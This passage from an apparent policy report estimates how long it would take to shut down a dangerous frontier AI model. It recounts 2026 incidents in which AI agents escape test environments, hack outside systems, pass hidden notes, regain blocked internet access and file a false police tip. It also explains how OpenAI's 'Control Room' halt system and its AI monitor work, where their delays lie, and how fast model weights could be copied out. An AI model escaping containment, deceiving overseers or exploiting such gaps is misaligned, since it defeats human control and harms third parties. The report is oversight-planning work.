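Some officials may not believe that a system is dangerous enough to justify such action. Trump told reporters in September that frontier models would be used for good, and "when they're not, I believe we are going to nab them" (quoted in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would do this. They might catch a criminal who misused a model, but a system that had escaped from a well-meaning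 company would be a different problem.

The evidence of danger is stronger than it was a year ago. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models escaped test environments and reached outside systems. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But none of the escapes caused a disaster, and a skeptical official can treat them as ordinary security failures.

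Officials do sometimes act despite doubt. In June, they acted within about a day on a jailbreak that may have been minor. They seem to demand more evidence when they don't want to act.

### Voters and Congress

Many voters would welcome firmer action. In a September 2026 poll cited by Klaassen and Frazier, six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will "someday destroy humanity", and half wanted a pause in development. This poll and the one on kill switches that Ted Lieu's office cites probably overstate support for a real shutdown, because it is easier to favor a pause than to give up a service one uses at work.

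Congress has not passed a law to address this concern. In September, Republican Senator John Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single objection can block. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that the attempt failed. Rand Paul, also a Republican, opposed the bill, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

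On September 29 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried the same shortcut with a bill on AI risk management and security. Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Cruz was negotiating a different AI bill at the time. By then bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

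A single objection was enough to block each bill, so the two objections do not prove that most senators opposed either one. But they show that party leaders had not made AI safety a high enough priority to spend several days of Senate time on it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found three AI bills in Congress in mid-September and no timetable for a vote on any of them.

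### Companies in and out of favor

The June order is good evidence that the government can act quickly against a frontier developer, but weak evidence of how it would treat a favored one. Basu calls Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a "MAGA bogeyman", and officials had distrusted the company for months. By contrast, Trump hosted OpenAI and its partners at the White House in January 2025 to announce Stargate, their $500 billion data center venture.

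Anthropic and OpenAI were treated very differently in 2026. Anthropic lost two models over a jailbreak that had done no known harm. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, and Nextgov reported in September that OpenAI agents had also accessed data from the Census Bureau and tried to hack an Education Department website. No public shutdown order against OpenAI followed, although private plaintiffs brought a class action over the Hugging Face attack, according to Duball.

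Factors other than favoritism may explain the difference in treatment. Anthropic was selling its models to foreigners, which gave Commerce officials an export to control, while OpenAI's models escaped during internal tests. The attacks were also over by the time officials could respond. And the administration did ask OpenAI in late June to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

OpenAI agreed to that request, so we don't know what the government would have done if the company had refused. Officials will most likely ask a favored company politely and give it more time. That could work well when the developer wants to stop the system as much as officials do, but an unwilling developer could use the extra time to delay.

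A company's standing with the government can also change quickly. Trump and Musk went from close allies to feuding in public within days in 2025, and later made up. A developer that relied on friendship with one president would be taking a considerable risk.

### The White House Accord

The administration's answer to the summer's incidents was a set of promises. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

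1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some in early December at a meeting with the administration's Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By December 31, each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.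 By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

A company that missed every deadline in the accord would break no law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outside auditor might have taken the warnings more seriously, but under the accord the auditor would have reported to OpenAI's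 board, not to the government.

The best argument for the accord is that it is already in place, while Congress has passed nothing comparable. The companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing. Good audits could also give officials and judges better evidence in a later dispute, if the companies shared them. But none of the four layers gives an official the power to stop a model, and Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave, which own much of the hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic use, are not signatories.

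The people who signed it disagree about what comes next. The text says that laws may eventually make sense, and Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both described it as a start. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation, but he has changed course before. He repealed President Biden's AI rules on his first day back in office, then ordered a review system for frontier models in June. Warner welcomed that order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", according to O'Brien (2026).

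### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) faced a similar choice over the 737 MAX, the best-selling aircraft of Boeing, America's largest exporter. A 737 MAX operated by Lion Air had crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. Investigators suspected new flight software that could push the plane's nose down if a single sensor gave a false reading. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the plane keep flying while Boeing changed the software. In an internal analysis in December 2018, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

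On Sunday, March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people aboard. Regulators then acted in this order:

| Day | Regulators that grounded or banned the plane | The FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, March 11 | China, then Indonesia | Told other regulators that the plane was airworthy |
| Tuesday, March 12 | Singapore, Australia, Malaysia, the UK, then the European Union | Said its review gave "no basis to order grounding the aircraft" |
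| Wednesday, March 13 | Canada, in the morning | Grounded the plane that afternoon |

Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, called Trump on Tuesday to assure him that the plane was safe. Trump himself announced the grounding on Wednesday, less than three days after China acted. Boeing then said it supported the decision.

The FAA said it was acting on new evidence. Investigators had found a part in the wreckage which suggested that the tail had been set to force the nose down, and refined satellite data showed that the plane's path resembled the Lion Air flight's. Canada's transport minister had cited satellite data a few hours earlier. The evidence was real, and it probably influenced the decision along with the bans in other countries. Passengers could see that nearly every other major regulator had banned the plane, and it would have been very hard for the FAA to keep it flying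 in the United States because of a disagreement about data.

The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States and cost Boeing around $20 billion. In January 2020 Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said Boeing's problems could cut US growth that year by up to half a percentage point. So a government did stop a national champion's main product at great economic cost, even though Boeing's European rival Airbus stood to gain. As with AI, the regulator relied heavily on the company's knowledge. Boeing employees did some of the safety certification for the FAA, just as officials now depend on AI developers to test their own models.

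The comparison fails in several important ways. A crash is public and undeniable, whereas a developer might be the only one to know that its model had escaped. The FAA acted only after two similar crashes had killed 346 people, and waiting for a second AI disaster could do much more harm.

The FAA also had clear legal power to issue an emergency order, which no agency has over AI models. The immediate disruption at home was small. American airlines had just over 70 of the planes, and Southwest, which had the most, flew 34 of them in a fleet of about 750.

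Foreign regulators also had more leverage over Boeing than they would have over an American AI developer. Each could ban the planes from its own airspace, and together they had grounded most of the world's 737 MAX fleet before the FAA acted. If the EU, the UK and Japan all banned an American model, the developer would lose customers, but its chips in Texas would keep running. The bans might still embarrass the US government into acting, particularly if the foreign governments published their evidence.

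### What could make action likelier

Officials would find it easier to act if they had agreed on the triggers beforehand. American stock exchanges already work this way. They stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day, and close until the next day when it falls 20 percent. The rule halted trading four times in March 2020, without anyone having to persuade the White House to act.

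A law could similarly suspend a model for 72 hours whenever it broke into an outside organization's systems or its developer could not account for every copy. A named official could override the suspension in writing, but would then have to defend letting the model run, rather than having to defend a shutdown. The rule would apply equally to favored and unfavored companies. However, AI incidents are harder to measure than share prices, and a developer might hide one to avoid the suspension. Keeping the suspension short and penalizing concealment heavily would reduce that temptation.

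An independent authority could make the decision when no simple trigger applied. Aviation again offers a model. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes separately from the FAA and publishes its findings, including criticism of the FAA. An AI equivalent would need its own engineers and the right to enter a developer's premises. Its independence would be hard to guarantee. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of several supposedly independent agencies while they challenged their removal in court, so a president might be able to dismiss the new authority's head for shutting down a favored company. Publishing the authority's findings immediately would at least make that politically damaging.

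Backup services would make a shutdown less disruptive. Hospitals, utilities and military units could arrange a second supplier in advance and practice switching to it, as they already practice for power cuts. The second supplier should be a different developer using different data centers, because an older model from the same company might be running in the building that officials needed to shut down.

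## How long would it take from first warning to confirmed shutdown?

A willing developer with good monitoring could stop a model on its own machines about 20 minutes after the first warning. If the developer fought the order in court, stopping the model could take between a few days and about five months. Nobody can put an upper limit on the time needed to confirm that every copy of an escaped system is gone. These totals add up the times for five steps (detect, decide, order, carry out and verify), using times from the 2026 incidents where available.

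### Weeks to notice

The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents reaching the internet without permission |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security investigation after agents cause an outage, then makes repairs and resumes testing |
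| July 8 | Agents regain internet access |
| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| July 19 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to start stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

The agents first reached the internet on May 26, 54 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. Someone at the company saw a warning sign within days, but the managers who handled the July 5 investigation did not realize how much the agents were communicating with each other. Most of the delay came from people failing to pass on or understand information the company already had, so better sensors alone would not have prevented it.

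Hugging Face detected the break-in within five days, but OpenAI apparently did not know that its agents had attacked another company until Hugging Face announced it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). Hugging Face also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. For the next five days, officials knew about an attack by an autonomous agent but had no developer to send an order to.

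Governments waited much longer to learn of incidents in two other cases. An OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June, and the authorities heard about it only in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw individual patients' records. In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune reported in October.

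Sometimes outsiders found the evidence. In September a group of researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki. A day later, the company acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

A system shutting down hospitals would attract attention sooner than a spam tip or a few thousand posts on an abandoned website, so these delays may be longer than in a real emergency. But a system trying to stay hidden could take longer to find than agents that were mostly trying to cheat on a test.

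Stricter reporting deadlines would solve only part of the problem. Both California's 15-day limit and the 48-hour limit that state agencies have recommended would start when the developer learned of an incident. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI went public a day after making the connection, well within either limit. A deadline might have revealed the Medicare breach sooner, depending on when OpenAI learned of it.

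### From alert to stopped output

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI decided that its monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, they must pause the training run or test.

On September 20 an agent that was supposed to be offline contacted a public chatbot. TechSpot reports that an alert came within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. The episode lasted up to 2 hours and 48 minutes. Detection took half the time the new limits allowed, but the run continued for about two hours after staff should have paused it.

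In November OpenAI described a central halt system, called Control Room, that can stop any of its frontier research jobs. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026) explains how it works:

1. A monitoring system, itself an AI model, reads the reasoning and actions of the model under test and flags a problem.
2. It sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
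3. The next time the job asks the servers to run the model, they check its status and refuse.

The third step can take up to 35 seconds because the servers briefly store earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to remove that delay. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse every request until it works again. This default matters because in July the agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and might have been able to disable an ordinary off switch.

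The 35 seconds are a maximum that OpenAI gives for its own design, not a time from a real emergency. OpenAI's *Control Room* counts them from the "decision to intervene", so they exclude the time between the first warning and that decision. In November, OpenAI was still extending the system to its less advanced research. It uses separate controls for public services such as ChatGPT.

### Two voluntary pauses

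OpenAI has also stopped work on a larger scale. The first pause began in late July and lasted two weeks, and the company announced it on August 18. It covered reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, on the latest models meant for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold afterward while staff tested safeguards on smaller runs.

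The second pause followed the September 20 escape and was broader. According to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026), Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that "all inference for our most capable models" would stay stopped until the company had strengthened its systems. Work resumed on October 1, 11 days after the escape, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026). OpenAI did not resume training the model involved and planned to train a replacement from scratch.

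These are the best recorded examples of a frontier developer stopping its own research, and they suggest that a willing company can do so without waiting for an official. They are weaker evidence about verification. The public learned of the September escape and the pause only on September 25, and had to take OpenAI's word that the work had stopped. After the July attack, OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to advise on the investigation and two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the models' behavior independently. Both reports appeared 38 days after the alert, on August 26.

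### Who would decide

OpenAI's staff could decide to stop a run because it was their own. A government would first have to settle who had the authority to order a stop, and three studies of emergency preparedness found that officials had done little to plan for that decision.

The RAND study by Somani and colleagues puts much of the initial responsibility on developers. It recommends that they write clear procedures for raising an alarm and practice them regularly, and that governments consider making incident reports mandatory. The study found that governments had no common framework for analyzing a loss of control, and that developers' own tests got little independent checking. It also warns that containment might fail if a system acquires substantial resources before anyone notices. The Hugging Face attack fits that warning fairly well, although the agents gained access and passwords,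 not a large new supply of chips.

Gruetzemacher divides decisions according to the kind of incident. In an accidental loss of control, such as many agents interacting too quickly for people to supervise, he favors automatic "circuit-breakers" that cut in without anyone's approval and are easy to reset. If the system is deliberately working against its operators, he wants people with national-security authority to approve increasingly severe steps. He sorts the responses into three classes:

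| Class | Accidental loss of control | System working against its operators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, human approval at set points | Closer monitoring, targeted isolation, AI tools used against the system |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing up national networks, emergency controls on compute | Closing networks, denying the system compute, an international response |
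| 2 | Shutdowns in many countries, cutting infrastructure links across borders | Shutting down power and industry, even at catastrophic cost |

Gruetzemacher argues for automation because some incidents could unfold faster than people can decide. Companies could install circuit-breakers now without much political controversy, but governments would need to create new procedures for severe measures.

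The two kinds of incident are hard to tell apart. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, not to overthrow their operators, so the July incident looks accidental. Yet they adapted when staff blocked them. OpenAI treated the outage as a security problem, made repairs and restarted the tests, and the agents were back on the internet by July 8. A circuit-breaker that was easy to reset could have led to the same mistake. A safer one would trip automatically but require someone to investigate before restarting.

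*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the think tank CNAS, proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, lead federal agencies on AI risk. The White House science office and the National Security Council would run a working group on AI and national security that would report regularly to Congress. Officials would also prepare plans for different scenarios so that they could act faster.

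Egan and her colleagues also wanted AI companies to help update the government's playbooks for cyber incidents, take part in regular exercises and join reviews after each incident. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan laid some groundwork, but they found it left open who had the authority to do what. Their proposals would help officials understand a crisis and coordinate their response, but would not give the testing office or the working group the power to order a shutdown.

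A year later it was still unclear who would decide. The Commerce Department made the decision in June, the director of national intelligence now leads the Super Intelligence Force, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give the power to the homeland security secretary. In June, officials took about a day to go from Amazon's warning to a signed letter, but they were dealing with a known company and a model it was selling openly. If several agencies disagreed about the evidence, a decision could plausibly take a week.

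### Three timelines

The table gives a fast and a slow version of each of three cases. In the first, all the computing takes place on a willing developer's machines. In the second, the developer has a dangerous project in its own data center, hides it for as long as possible and then challenges the shutdown order. In the third, copies of the model are running on other people's machines.

"Recorded" means the time comes from a real event, sometimes of a different kind. "Company limit" means a maximum OpenAI has set or stated for itself.

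| Step | Willing developer, own machines | Unwilling developer who goes to court | Machines the developer does not control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 15 minutes (recorded, September 20) to 54 days (recorded, Hugging Face) | 1 day (estimate) to 3 months (recorded, Medicare portal) | 5 days (recorded, Hugging Face) to 3 months (recorded, Medicare portal) |
| Decide | 3 minutes (recorded, for a person to respond) to 30 minutes (company limit) | 1 day (recorded, June order) to 1 week (estimate) | 1 day (recorded, June order) to 1 week (estimate) |
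| Order | Not needed | 1 day (estimate) to 55 days (recorded, steel ruling) | 1 day to 1 week (estimate) |
| Carry out | 35 seconds (company limit) to 2.5 hours (recorded, September 20) | 1 to 2 days (estimate) | 1 day (estimate) to 14 days (legal deadline for a search warrant), for machines already found |
| **Time until the machines stop** | **19 minutes to 54 days** | **4 days to 5 months** | **8 days to 4 months, for known copies** |
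| Verify | 11 days (recorded, September pause) to 38 days (recorded, July investigation) | 1 week to 1 month (estimate) | No known limit |
| **Time until confirmed** | **11 days to 3 months** | **11 days to 6 months** | **Unknown** |

The figures for a willing developer are the most reliable because nearly all of them come from one company's actual incidents. But the two verification times include time spent on repairs and reports, so checking only that the machines had stopped would take less time. The fast total also assumes that the automatic shutdown works, but it failed on September 20.

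In the fast version of the second case, a judge grants a restraining order within a day, and either the developer obeys it or marshals get inside and switch off the computers. In the slow version, a judge suspends the order until the Supreme Court rules, which takes as long as it did in the steel case, and the site then takes two days to use up its diesel at full power. Courts often take longer. Anthropic waited six months for a California judge to rule fully on the Pentagon's measures, although it had won a temporary suspension after 27 days.

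The third column uses the Hugging Face attack only to estimate how quickly a victim might notice. The models in that attack were still running on OpenAI's computers, so staff could stop them once they knew what was happening. If a copy were stolen, federal agents would have to find each machine running it, and they normally have 14 days to carry out a US search warrant.

The Justice Department's 2011 action against Coreflood, a malicious program that stole banking details, is one useful precedent for stopping unwanted software on other people's computers. Within about ten days of the court order, signals from infected American computers had fallen from nearly 800,000 to under 100,000, according to the department. That was quick, but about an eighth of the signals were still arriving. Coreflood was also an easier target because it obeyed a stop command, and infected computers could be detected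 when it contacted the replacement server. An AI system that was avoiding detection might not obey such a command or contact the server.

### Which step takes longest

In the fast versions, where monitoring works, verification is the longest step. It takes nearly all of the 11 days with a willing developer and about two-thirds of the total time with an unwilling one. In the slow versions, detection takes longest, at 54 of the 92 days with a willing developer and about half of the six months with an unwilling one. The court case takes another 30 percent of those six months.

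Carrying out the order was not the longest step in either of the first two cases. Cutting Control Room's 35 seconds to zero would shorten the fastest stop by about 3 percent and make no noticeable difference to the slow one. Making the automatic shutdown reliable would save more time, since its failure in September added two and a half hours. But OpenAI might have saved seven weeks if it had recognized the significance of what its staff saw in late May.

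Planning can shorten some of the other steps. Officials could agree in advance on who decides and draft a restraining order. Gruetzemacher adds that officials would hesitate less if society were better prepared for the disruption. Verification is harder to speed up because ruling out hidden copies would require accounting for every place the weights had been.

### How far a project could advance in the meantime

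These delays matter more if AI can speed up AI research. If automated researchers multiply a project's normal pace by *m*, a delay of *d* days allows *m* × *d* days of normal progress.

Published estimates of *m* vary widely. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimate that once AI has fully automated AI research, there is about a 60 percent chance of more than three years' progress in under a year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten years' progress. Those outcomes correspond to average multipliers above 3 and 10. In the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo and colleagues, a fictional company's AI researchers eventually improve its algorithms about 50 times faster than normal.

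In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society much more slowly, over decades, because organizations need time to adopt new technology and many kinds of knowledge come only from real-world experience. They do not give a multiplier, so the first column below, which assumes no acceleration, stands in for their view.

| Delay | No acceleration | 3 times faster | 10 times faster | 50 times faster |
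|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours (the September 20 run) | 3 hours | 9 hours | 30 hours | 6 days |
| 4 days (fast court case) | 4 days | 12 days | 40 days | 7 months |
| 54 days (Hugging Face detection) | 54 days | 5 months | 18 months | 7 years |
| 5 months (slow court case) | 5 months | 15 months | 4 years | 21 years |

If progress accelerates only a little, a government could usually wait for the courts to finish. At ten times the normal pace, developers would make four years' worth of normal progress during the slow court case, and the model that officials stopped might have little in common with the one in their evidence. The highest column deserves the least weight because it assumes that a company could keep up a pace from one fictional scenario for months, even though experiments need chips and easy improvements may run out.

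The main concern here is an unwilling developer with a large cluster, because it would have enough chips to turn faster research into better models. A copy on four rented servers would have too few chips for that, but escaped copies could still spread or do harm without faster research. The Hugging Face intrusion spread across multiple groups of servers in about two days.

Copying a model is even faster. At 10 billion bits per second, sending out a large model's weights takes 13 minutes, less than the 15 minutes that OpenAI's monitor may have needed to raise the September alert. A developer can gain time by limiting how fast data can leave the building. At 100 million bits per second, the same copy would take about 22 hours.
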